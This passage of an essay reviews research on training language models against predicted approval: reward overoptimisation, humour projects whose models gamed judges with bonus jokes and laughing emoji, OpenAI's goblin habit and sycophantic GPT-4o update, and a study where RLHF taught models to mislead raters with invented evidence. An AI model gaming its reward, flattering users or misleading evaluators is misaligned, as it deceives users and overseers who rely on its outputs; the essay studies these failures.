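If the variance of the predictor's scores is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum training time is ten times longer. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a predictor sometimes gave better results than training directly on the true reward, because the predictor's scores were more spread out.

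This result concerns how fast a generator learns, and accuracy still matters. A less accurate predictor is more likely to reward texts that people would dislike, so a generator may quickly learn the wrong thing from it. The result also doesn't affect best-of-*n* selection, which uses only the order of the scores. But it does undermine the practice of choosing a predictor by its place in accuracy rankings. Razin and colleagues add that these rankings are usually based on accuracy on existing texts rather than the generator's own.

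### Whether better predictors will remove the problem

Overoptimisation may become less of a problem as predictors improve. The reward model that rewarded "pls halp" was very small by current standards, and larger predictors did better in the synthetic experiments. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a similar finding for methods that train a generator directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. A model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion.

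For selection, this hope may be justified. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, quality peaked at about 1,400 candidates. If a better predictor halved β, the peak would move to a KL of 25, or roughly 200 billion candidates. Under the formula, quality would still decline beyond that point, but no one would generate enough candidates to reach it.

A better predictor delays the peak, but removing it requires much more. Two scores are *unhackable* if no change to a generator can raise its average on one while lowering its average on the other. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, when any mixture of outputs is possible, two scores are unhackable only if one of them is constant. Aouad and colleagues describe the other case, in which both scores rank every possible generator in the same order. A predictor fitted to a limited number of ratings will almost certainly meet neither condition,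 so some change to the generator will raise the predictor's average score while lowering people's average rating. The proof does not show that training will find that change, or how far people's ratings would fall if it did.

Reinforcement learning is more likely than selection to find content that the predictor overrates. Best-of-*n* can only choose from what the original generator writes, and its KL divergence from that generator grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. In the synthetic experiments, the KL divergence of an unpenalised generator grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the training roughly quadrupled it. Predictors improve much more slowly. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about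 1.8.

Generators are improving too, and the evidence is mixed on whether better ones exploit predictors more. The two generator sizes in the synthetic experiments overoptimised about equally, but *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites work in which more capable systems often scored higher on a flawed reward and lower on the true one. Gao and colleagues thought their formulas might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate a predictor, which their own models could not do. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that giving the predictor more ability to reason is not a dependable defence. It also reports that refitting the predictor to fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, though each round helps less than the one before.

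Anyone training against a predictor needs to know where quality peaks, but the predicted score can't show this because it keeps rising after the peak. The formulas can't locate the peak in advance for a new audience either, because α and β have to be estimated from true scores. Someone has to show people the generator's current output and ask whether it is still improving.

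## What models write when a predicted audience trains them

Several researchers and hobbyists have trained language models to be funny by rewarding them with automatic scores. Few then asked a panel of people to rate the results, so most of the evidence comes from those scores, counts of words, and the experimenters' own reading.

### Jokes trained on GPT-4.1's scores

In a 2025 experiment that Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, cites as a precedent, a blogger had Qwen3-8B, a small language model, write jokes and had GPT-4.1 score them. The training method was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which most of the later projects also used. The generator writes a group of jokes for the same prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes each joke more or less likely according to its *advantage*:

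advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If four jokes score 5, 5, 6 and 8, their advantages are about −0.8, −0.8, 0 and +1.6, so the last joke becomes more likely and the first two less likely. Scores of 5.00, 5.00, 5.01 and 5.03 would give the same advantages. So when a judge can barely tell the jokes apart, its random errors affect training as strongly as real differences would.

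The blogger first asked GPT-4.1 to rate how funny each joke was from 1 to 5, and Qwen kept repeating well-known jokes. The blogger then wrote a longer rubric with separate marks for humour and originality. The average score rose, but the jokes became absurd. Qwen often added "bonus jokes" after the main one, and GPT-4.1 rewarded them. A joke with a tiny alien spaceship tacked on got 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality.

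Under a second rubric, GPT-4.1 scored jokes only on how funny they were, taking originality into account. Scores rose again, reaching 9 out of 10 for the best jokes, one of which was about a timeshare in hell. GPT-4.1's high ratings for jokes in which the devil swindles people worried the blogger, who went back to an earlier version of the joke-writing model and trained it again. The top-scoring joke from that run begins with a cat and a laser pointer, then adds wizardry, a portal to a realm of snacks, a union of mice and an accidental LinkedIn message.

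The blogger didn't find it funny. That is one person's opinion rather than a rating study. Several readers agreed, but they had already seen what the blogger thought. Still, it fits Heilig's finding that OpenAI's models gave high marks to literary nonsense.

Readers tried to make the models better judges of jokes. One lowered Claude's score for the winning joke from 6 to 3 by warning it that some of the jokes were bad and asking it to be completely honest. Someone else tried this and still got a 7. Another reader tried many prompts on OpenAI's models, including one saying that non sequiturs aren't funny, but none reliably brought the scores below 7 or 8. A reader who told a model to save all the humour for the last sentence got a baffling joke about finding one's family history in a sourdough starter. GPT-4o and Claude both rated it above the most popular joke of all time on a Reddit forum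 for clean jokes. Showing the judge some examples with scores seemed to help, but nobody tested this on more than a few jokes.

One participant also reversed the reward, so that Qwen earned points for jokes the judge rated unfunny. In the top entry, a dog announced that he was not a dog person, and the participant thought this was funnier than the jokes Qwen wrote when trained to be funny. With a different generator, the same reward led to long strings of meaningless characters, which the judge, probably correctly, scored 10 out of 10 for unfunniness.

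### A simulated listener's laughter

Larson wanted a model that could be good-humoured in ordinary conversation. In the training conversations, two language models worked together on an office task such as sorting a supply closet. One of them sometimes teased, complained or joked. Larson trained the other, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had instructions to reply naturally but not to be funny. After each of its replies, a third model continued the conversation as the listener, and the humour score depended on the probability that the listener's response would begin with laughter:

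humour score = (ln(probability of laughter) + 18.4) ÷ 18.4

The score is 1 if laughter is certain and 0 if its probability is one in 100 million or less. It uses no human ratings.

Larson then looked for ways to raise the score without making replies wittier. Adding "Haha!" to the end of a reply raised the log probability of laughter by an average of 6.36 across 500 conversations, which makes laughter about 580 times as likely and adds about 0.35 to the humour score. Some of this effect may be realistic, since people do laugh along with others, but it has little to do with whether the reply was witty. On turns that followed a laugh from the conversation partner, leaving that laugh in the transcript rather than removing it also raised the score by 0.10, whatever the trained model had said.

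To fix this, Larson deleted laughter by either speaker from the copy of the conversation that the listener model reads. Eight of the tested additions, including "lol" and "hahaha", then had almost no effect. But the filter missed three of the emoji and the emoticon "xD", which still raised the log probability by 4.4 to 5.6. Adding "(laughs)" raised it by 2.06.

Larson also tested an alternative reward meant to measure surprise directly. For each reply, a model predicted an ordinary continuation of the conversation and one with a twist. Larson compared these with the actual reply using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A reply passed if it was far enough from the ordinary continuation and closer to the one with the twist. Twelve of 50 witty replies passed, as did 13 of 50 replies whose words had been shuffled. A separate fluency test could identify the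 shuffled replies perfectly, but adding it to the surprise test also excluded some witty replies, and the combination failed other checks. Larson did not use either version in training.

Larson planted all these exploits. The trained model did not find them, although some remained available. The most common of the four unfiltered additions appeared at most 15 times in 16,000 replies, and the others no more than twice.

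The final version of the model raised the humour score by 0.0092, short of the 0.015 target Larson had set in advance. This makes laughter about 18% more likely. Before the fix, a single "Haha!" would have raised the score for one reply by nearly 40 times as much. Two repeat evaluations gave gains of 0.0148 and 0.0086. The score probably did rise slightly, but no people rated the conversations, so nobody knows whether they became funnier.

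A broader score, which also covered staying on topic and avoiding repetition, rose much more, from 0.65 to 0.74. Its formula implies that the humour gain accounts for only about 3% of the rise. About two-thirds came from fewer conversations scoring zero, down from 184 to 110 out of 1,000. A single reply containing Chinese characters or text between asterisks could reduce a conversation's score to zero, so the model had mostly learned to avoid mistakes.

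In another project, a developer made *jokegen2-1t-rl* by training Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, to write comedy. The developer broke funniness down into written criteria, such as being specific, concise and committed to one premise. A smaller model graded each response on every criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of the grades. A few hundred steps into training, the model was putting a laughing emoji at the end of every sentence, because responses with emoji got higher grades. The developer added a rule that gave zero to any response with signs of laughter, hedging, an explanation of the joke or typical chatbot phrases.

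The two models may have behaved differently because they wrote differently before reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen what a generator already does occasionally. The developer had first trained Kimi on tweets and other social media posts, so it probably used laughing emoji from the start, while Larson's model almost never did. If so, Larson's filter might fail with a generator that writes more like people on social media.

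The developer had also tried to learn from likes on TikTok comments, but some of the most popular comments were only laughing emoji. Asking GPT-4o-mini to write funny and unfunny versions of the same material did not work either. The "funny" versions were long and manic, and the "unfunny" ones were often closer to real deadpan humour.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case in a widely used product. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The habit grew with later models.

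OpenAI's staff found that ChatGPT mentioned goblins most often to users who had chosen a style called "Nerdy". This style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. The style's instructions asked for playful language, which may explain some of this. To find out whether training was also responsible, the staff compared responses to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

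OpenAI does not say how it computed this reward, so the case may not involve a model of human ratings. OpenAI also does not say how large the advantage was.

OpenAI applied the reward only to responses in the Nerdy style, but as mentions of goblins increased there during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in other responses. Some responses written during training also became examples for later models to imitate. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy style, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI withdrew the style in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

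OpenAI noticed all this from complaints and word counts rather than from a fall in any test score. It concedes that one goblin in an answer can be charming. The trouble is seeing them in answer after answer. A predictor that scores each answer separately cannot detect this repetition, even if it perfectly predicts how people would rate each answer on its own. The same problem affects jokes. Larson cites a 2023 study in which more than 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT were repeats of the same 25.

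### Training on people's own ratings

The jokes, conversations and comedy above came from models trained on judges' scores. Any human ratings that influenced those scores came from the judges' general training. Two other projects first fitted a predictor to people's ratings.

Gwern was the only rater in his 2019–2020 trials, described in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*. He abandoned poetry early because the samples took too long to rate and each was broken in a different way. For music, the generator wrote folk tunes in a text notation, and Gwern listened to about ten seconds of each tune in a pair and chose the better one. He rated 7,429 pairs across 23 rounds of training and rating, which took him more than 40 hours.

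Training repeatedly collapsed, with the generator writing the same note or short phrase over and over. The predictor apparently could not identify exact repetition as bad. Gwern wrote a long list of repetitive patterns and automatically marked any tune containing one as the loser, but this did not stop the collapses. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original generator did not stop them either, and made the collapse sudden instead of gradual.

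For the final test, Gwern stopped training before the expected collapse and compared the new model's tunes with the ordinary model's, without knowing which was which. He preferred the new model's tune in 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44% (his own page says 46%). With this many comparisons, the result is consistent with no difference. It is still unusually informative because Gwern had also supplied the training ratings, so a difference in taste between rater and judge can't explain the failure.

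Gwern thought the most likely cause was too few ratings, since some earlier tasks had needed up to 60,000. He also suspected the automatic ratings, which made up about 70% of the total. Many of these were for tunes with invalid notation, so the predictor may have learned to recognise broken notation rather than good music.

*Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals* (Lange, 2026), a master's thesis from Sweden, used far more ratings. Lange fitted a predictor to New Yorker caption ratings, using 100 pairs of captions for each of 140 cartoons and excluding captions with fewer than 50 votes. He first trained a small language model to imitate the funniest tenth of the human-written captions, then used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted funniness of the captions it wrote.

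Some versions had a second reward for captions that were unexpected but still relevant. A caption counted as unexpected if a frozen copy of the generator assigned it a low probability, and as relevant if the copy could infer the cartoon's description from it. None of the versions improved on the model trained only to imitate people. Some were statistically indistinguishable from it, and others collapsed into garbled text that earned high rewards. Two other training algorithms also failed to improve on the imitation model.

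Lange then had participants rank three captions for each of 20 cartoons: one written by a person, one from the imitation model, and one from a model trained by reinforcement learning on an equal mix of the two rewards. Across 920 rankings, participants strongly preferred the human captions and did not rank the reinforcement learning model's captions above the imitation model's. This is better evidence than a single experimenter's opinion, but the study used only 20 captions from each model, so it could have missed a modest improvement. It also did not test captions from a model trained on predicted funniness alone.

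Lange concluded that both rewards responded to incongruity whether or not the reader could make sense of it. In one contest, the cartoon showed hunters as skin parasites, and people preferred the caption "Pachydermatologists". The predictor scored it −0.86 and gave +0.93 to "I prefer it to the spray", a joke that would suit almost any cartoon about skin treatment. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores give the weaker caption an 86% chance of winning.

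The shuffled replies that passed Larson's surprise test show a similar weakness, and the absurd jokes that Qwen wrote for GPT-4.1 may show it too. A good joke is surprising and then makes sense. Random words and pointless plot twists are also surprising, but much easier for a generator to produce.

### Preference training that changed little

In *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), the generator neither improved nor collapsed. Larger models wrote 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked them. Ajayi and Mitra fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters to imitate the ten best jokes for each prompt, then tried two ways of training it further on the rankings. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred joke in a pair more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. The other method, O-GRPO, calculates advantages as GRPO does, but for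 the existing 24 jokes instead of new ones.

The three versions received these ratings on the Elo scale when they wrote jokes for 400 new prompts:

| Training | Llama as judge | Qwen 2.5 72B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1,128 | 1,132 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 1,124 | 1,138 |
| Imitation, then O-GRPO | 1,071 | 1,080 |

DPO made no significant difference, and O-GRPO made the jokes worse according to both judges. Llama had ranked the training data, so if the extra training had taught the model to exploit Llama's ranking patterns, its ratings from Llama should have risen. The most likely reason they did not is that the imitation examples were already the jokes Llama had ranked highest, so training on the rankings could add little.

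Ajayi and Mitra blame O-GRPO's result on the distribution of its advantages. Most jokes had negative advantages, so they think training mainly discouraged weak jokes and did little to reinforce good ones. Their formula suggests a simpler explanation. It gives every joke a positive weight, so the model learned to imitate all 24 jokes for each prompt, even the worst, though it imitated those less strongly, whereas the imitation-only version learned from just the ten best.

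Three people also compared 60 pairs of jokes, and Llama agreed with their consensus on 35 of them (58.3%). Ajayi and Mitra describe this as well above chance, but if each judgement was a simple choice between two jokes, random guessing would do at least as well about one time in eight. The pairs covered 12 categories with five in each, too few to compare the training methods.

In a further test, they trained the model on 998 jokes by Shaun Eli, a stand-up comedian, and its rating fell from 1,084 to 653. They argue that stand-up works less well on the page because it depends on live delivery. Llama may also underrate such jokes, and without human ratings there is no way to tell how much each explanation contributes.

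### Exploited predictors and weak signals

Training a generator on a predictor's scores can fail to produce writing that amuses people in two ways. If the score rises substantially but people's ratings do not, training has exploited the predictor. If the score hardly changes, the predictor may have given the generator too little to learn from.

| Project | What supplied the score | Result of training | Who judged the result |
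|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B jokes | GPT-4.1 with a rubric | Higher scores, absurd jokes | The blogger and some readers |
| *jokegen2-1t-rl* | A language model with written criteria | Laughing emoji after every sentence | The developer |
| Larson | A simulated listener's chance of laughing | A very small gain in the humour score | No people |
| OpenAI | An undisclosed reward for a playful style | More goblins and gremlins | Staff and users, informally |
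| Gwern | A predictor of one person's ratings | Repeated notes, or no improvement | Gwern, in 210 blind comparisons |
| Lange | A predictor of caption ratings, often with a second reward | Garbled text, or no improvement | Participants, in 920 rankings |
| HumorGen | Llama's rankings | No improvement, or worse jokes | Two language models, and people on 60 pairs |

The emoji are the clearest example of exploitation, since putting a laughing emoji after every sentence obviously does not make a text funnier. Lange's garbled captions are nearly as clear. Gwern's repeated notes are probably exploitation too, though unstable training may also have contributed. The case of Qwen and GPT-4.1 also looks like exploitation if the blogger's taste is typical.

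Larson's humour score and HumorGen's extra training suggest a weak signal instead. Random variation may be part of the reason in Larson's case. Before Larson changed the software to make scores more consistent, two scores for the same reply could differ by about 0.06, roughly seven times the final gain. Even after the change, scores varied when the computer handled many requests at once. A researcher can detect a small gain despite this variation by averaging over many conversations, but a generator that learns from small groups of attempts has much less data to work with.

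A scorer that predicts human ratings in one setting may also fail to give a useful signal in another. Larson took a scorer fitted to ratings of New Yorker captions and used it to rank replies in the office conversations. Its rankings tended to be the opposite of the simulated listener's. Larson reviewed the replies and favoured the listener's rankings, though in many cases neither reply was funny. Nobody else rated the replies, so it is unclear which scorer came closer to most people's taste.

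A fairly inexpensive rating study could settle the Qwen case. The blogger could save the model before training, halfway through and at the end, have each version write 100 jokes, and ask people to choose between jokes from different stages without telling them which stage each came from. With 400 independent choices for each pair of stages, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. If people preferred the final jokes, GPT-4.1's scores would have been right and the blogger's taste unusual. If they preferred the jokes from halfway through, the jokes would have improved and then got worse, as OpenAI's summaries did. If they had no preference, Qwen would have raised its scores with features that people don't care about.

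Such a study should also ask participants whether they had heard each joke before, since Qwen first responded to the reward by repeating old ones. Each participant should read a dozen or more jokes from the same version, because readers may find the fifth joke about the devil less funny than the first.

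## When people's approval is not the thing wanted

Even a perfect predictor of people's ratings is useful only if its user wants high ratings, or if high ratings are a good sign of what the user wants. A generator trained on such a predictor would soon stop putting a laughing emoji after every sentence, because readers would rate that poorly. But it might still write medical advice that patients like and that makes their health worse.

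### Approval as value and approval as evidence

Being funny is largely a matter of amusing people. If listeners understand a joke, hear it in ordinary conditions and all find it amusing, it is hard to see what someone could mean by insisting that it isn't funny. A critic who says so usually means that a more experienced audience wouldn't laugh, which is still a claim about people's amusement.

Patients' approval of a medical treatment is only evidence that it works. They could all be pleased with a drug that shortens their lives, since its effect on survival doesn't depend on their opinion. A textbook falls between a joke and a drug, because pupils' reactions determine whether it is enjoyable but not whether they have learned anything from it.

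When approval is only evidence of what is wanted, a better predictor of approval can help only so much. Suppose readers' approval of a set of explanations correlates at 0.5 with how much they learn, and a predictor's scores correlate at 0.8 with their approval. If the scores are related to learning only through approval, they correlate with learning at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The top score among 100 explanations would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected benefit of choosing that explanation is 2.5 × 0.4 = 1.0. A perfect predictor of approval would raise this to 1.25, and collecting more ratings could not raise it further. For the best of 100 jokes aimed at the raters' own audience, where approval and value are nearly the same, the same improvement in the predictor would raise the expected benefit from about 2.0 to about 2.5.

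This calculation assumes that approval stays equally good evidence when someone trains a generator to win it. The generator may learn habits that please readers but teach them less, such as sounding certain when the evidence is weak. The explanations could then get worse while a perfectly accurate predictor of approval gives them higher scores.

### Hard cases

Suppose a sitcom joke gets laughs only when the producers add recorded laughter. Laughter is only evidence of amusement, because people often laugh along at things they don't find funny. If viewers are doing that, counting laughs overrates the joke. But the recording may make viewers more amused. In that case the broadcast is funnier than the script, and its ratings will be too high for someone who wants to print the joke in a book. A producer could find out which is happening by randomly giving viewers a version with or without the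 recording and asking how amused they were. Amusement is still the right target, as long as someone measures it directly and in the right setting.

A joke can also be funny once and tiresome the tenth time. A rating from a first hearing accurately measures how funny the joke was then, which is all a wedding speaker needs. But a chatbot that jokes with the same person every day should be judged on the whole series of jokes, as OpenAI's goblins showed. Judging the series takes longer, but it still measures amusement.

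A joke that amuses people by demeaning someone is a harder case. The amusement may be genuine, since some cruel jokes are probably funny. The people it demeans may not be among the raters, and even if they are, averaging their ratings with everyone else's treats an insult as a low score for humour. A publisher may agree that the joke is funny and still reject it for the harm it does, so an accurate prediction of amusement would not be enough to decide what to publish.

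Readers' approval is a bad guide to whether an explanation is correct when a wrong explanation feels clear. For example, someone might explain that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. This is simple and fits everyday experience of heat, but the Earth is nearest the Sun in early January, during the northern winter. Readers who don't know this could easily prefer it to a correct explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis. If they did, a model that predicted their ratings perfectly would score the wrong explanation higher, and ratings from more readers like them would favour the same explanation.

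### Stereotypes and humour scores

Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement Undermines Safety*, studied whether choosing jokes for predicted funniness also favours harmful ones. They had six language models write five endings for each of 10,000 joke openings from Reddit. The openings contained no stereotypes, but all came from jokes that did, so stereotyped endings were more likely than they would be with typical jokes. A predictor fitted to Reddit upvotes scored how funny the results were, and other models rated how stereotyped and how toxic (abusive or hateful) they were.

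When the researchers kept the highest-scoring ending for each opening, average humour scores were up to 7% higher for stereotyped jokes and about 6% higher for toxic ones. A language-model judge rated 81% of strongly stereotyped jokes hilarious, compared with 69% of jokes without stereotypes. Its humour ratings correlated only weakly with stereotyping (0.10) and toxicity (0.21), but selecting the top-rated jokes can magnify the effect of a weak correlation. If humour and toxicity ratings both followed a bell curve, the joke this judge rated funniest out of 100 would be about half a standard deviation more toxic than average.

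The judge and the predictor could share a bias that people lack, so Dogra and colleagues also used satirical headlines that three language models had written and people had already marked as funny or not. Stereotypes appeared in 20.5% of GPT-4's funny headlines and 9.1% of its others, which match counts of only 8 out of 39 and 5 out of 55. Across all three models, the counts work out at 25 of 117 funny headlines and 21 of 158 others, a gap of eight percentage points with a margin of error of about nine. The toxicity results are even less informative, because the model that rated the headlines classified more than 80% of the original, serious ones as toxic.

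The study therefore gives good evidence that automatic humour scores favour stereotypes, but only weak evidence that people do. Dogra and colleagues recommend measuring humour and harm separately and trading them off openly. Telling the models not to be offensive reduced the share of stereotyped jokes from 61% to 52% for one model and from 61% to 44% for another.

### Raters who accepted wrong answers

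*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for approval can raise approval without improving the answers. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the method OpenAI used in its summary experiment.

In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

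| Task and training score | Change in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

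The outputs hardly became more correct. In the first row, people ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the students thought of.

In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the original paper's code and found serious flaws in the question-answering task. During training, the software cut passages to less than a tenth of their average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

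The critics then repeated the second experiment with full passages and a newer model that was allowed to reason before answering, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the original shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance. The programming task had milder flaws, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect on that task.

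That version also includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that cutting long texts is common in practice and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated raters who have no time to check a long source. The second point is only partly convincing, because the people in the study could consult the passage for three minutes, while the reward model had no access to it.

The critics did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would find the more accurate model's remaining mistakes easier to spot. The original result still shows that real people's approval can rise without the answers improving, at least when the training score does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It is weak evidence of how often this happens when the score does distinguish them.

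### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was markedly more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users when it should not have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

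The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI did not publish a test that removed the changes one at a time, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

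The trial before release is stronger evidence against the premise. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, though their main concern was tone and style. OpenAI released it because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The approval came from the users themselves, so the mistake was not due to a predictor misjudging them. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

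### How strongly people prefer agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how ordinary ratings could teach a model to flatter users. If raters tend to choose answers that accept the user's premise, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training a language model to maximise that score makes it agree more, including with false premises.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in three large collections of human choices between chatbot answers. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user, after checking its grades against people's. They also recorded whether the user's claim was valid, because agreeing with someone who is right is not flattery.

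| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak, and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. It also depended on who was choosing and how the researchers asked. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that raters generally like flattery and that models learn it from them.

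A weak preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a generator. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF. A reward model that learns this preference will score the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers higher every time, and training will keep making the generator more agreeable unless another reward counteracts it.

A single thumbs-up can also combine judgements that users are well placed to make with ones they aren't. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for people's well-being, argues that models trained on approval learn to confuse emotional support with endorsement of what the user believes. Someone in distress can judge well whether a reply comforted them, but if they are mistaken about what is happening to them, they are a poor judge of whether it should have agreed with them.

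Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm of this kind in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers note that these ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer to the chatbot, which users would not necessarily give up after thinking it over.

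### Slower, better-informed and later judgements

One reply is that people approve of bad answers because they judge too quickly, with too little information. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of judging later. When a customer buying a television rates a shopping chatbot immediately after their conversation, the rating depends on how they expect the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. Once the television arrives, the customer knows whether it has the resolution they needed.

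The researchers trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings made after the outcome was known, using a large language model to simulate the customers and outcomes. In ten shopping scenarios, 200 real people then tried the chatbots and rated them before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements. The researchers valued an unsuitable purchase at −1, no purchase at 0, and a suitable purchase at the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

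| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating (out of 5) | Later rating (out of 5) | Average value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People gave the two chatbots almost the same immediate ratings, although one of them typically led to a bad purchase. This is good evidence that people's approval can match value much more closely when they judge later.

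Simulating the outcome avoided having to wait for it, but this was easy here because the researchers had a list of every product's features. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation would help, since the chatbot's sales talk cannot influence it. That argument works when the product and the talk are separate, but an explanation is itself the product. A simulation of what pupils learn from an explanation must take its text as input, so a generator could learn to exploit the simulation's mistakes.

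Waiting for real outcomes loses most of the speed that made a predictor attractive. Ye and Benton have experts judge the generator's latest work after each round of training. This is practical if judging takes a day, but five rounds would take five school terms if each judgement had to wait for the end of a term.

Giving raters more time is less drastic but still takes many hours of work. The passages in the question-answering study take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. One person judging 1,000 answers at three minutes each needs 50 hours. Having three people read the whole passage for every answer would take 750 hours, though they could reduce this by judging several answers about the same passage together.

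Delaying the rating also helps only if people eventually discover the mistake. Sharma and colleagues found that some users had sent personal messages written by Claude and immediately regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Others had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of them still believed the theories and expressed no regret. Asking them for a second rating a month later would probably produce another thumbs-up, so someone would have to check whether the theories were true.

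## Whether textbooks can be judged without testing students

A predictor of textbook quality might estimate how easy the text looks, whether teachers approve of it, whether students like it, or how much they learn from it. A chapter on fractions could do well on the first three by using short sentences, covering the whole curriculum and making students laugh, yet leave them unable to add a half and a third. Schools buy textbooks mostly so that students learn, but learning takes the longest to measure, so people have often relied on one of the other three.

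### Fitting a formula to readers

For about a century, American researchers have built predictors of how hard a text is. *The Principles of Readability* (DuBay, 2004) traces the first to 1923, when Bertha Lively and Sidney Pressey wanted to help schools choose science textbooks. Teachers were spending whole lessons explaining technical words, so Lively and Pressey compared each book's vocabulary with a list of 10,000 common English words.

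In 1928 Mabel Vogel and Carleton Washburne used regression to predict the average reading-test score of a book's readers from four counts from its text, such as the number of different words in a sample of 1,000. They had asked nearly 37,000 children which books they had read and liked, and used the 700 books that at least 25 children had named. The predictions correlated with the children's scores at 0.845. Four decades later, Ellis Page's essay scorer used the same basic design.

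Most later formulas predicted comprehension. Their designers relied on the McCall–Crabbs lessons, a set of short passages with questions and tables that convert the number of correct answers into a grade level. McLaughlin (1969), for example, used 390 of these passages to turn a count of long words in 30 sentences into a measure of difficulty.

The best-known formula dates from the 1940s. Flesch, in *How to Write Plain English*, gives it as:

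score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores on the Flesch Reading Ease scale mean easier text. Flesch found that comics averaged 92 and the Harvard Law Review 32, and he set 60 as the minimum for plain English.

Edgar Dale and Jeanne Chall's 1948 formula uses familiar words in place of short ones. A word is difficult if it does not appear on a list of words that most fourth-grade pupils know:

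score = 0.1579 × (percentage of difficult words) + 0.0496 × (words per sentence)

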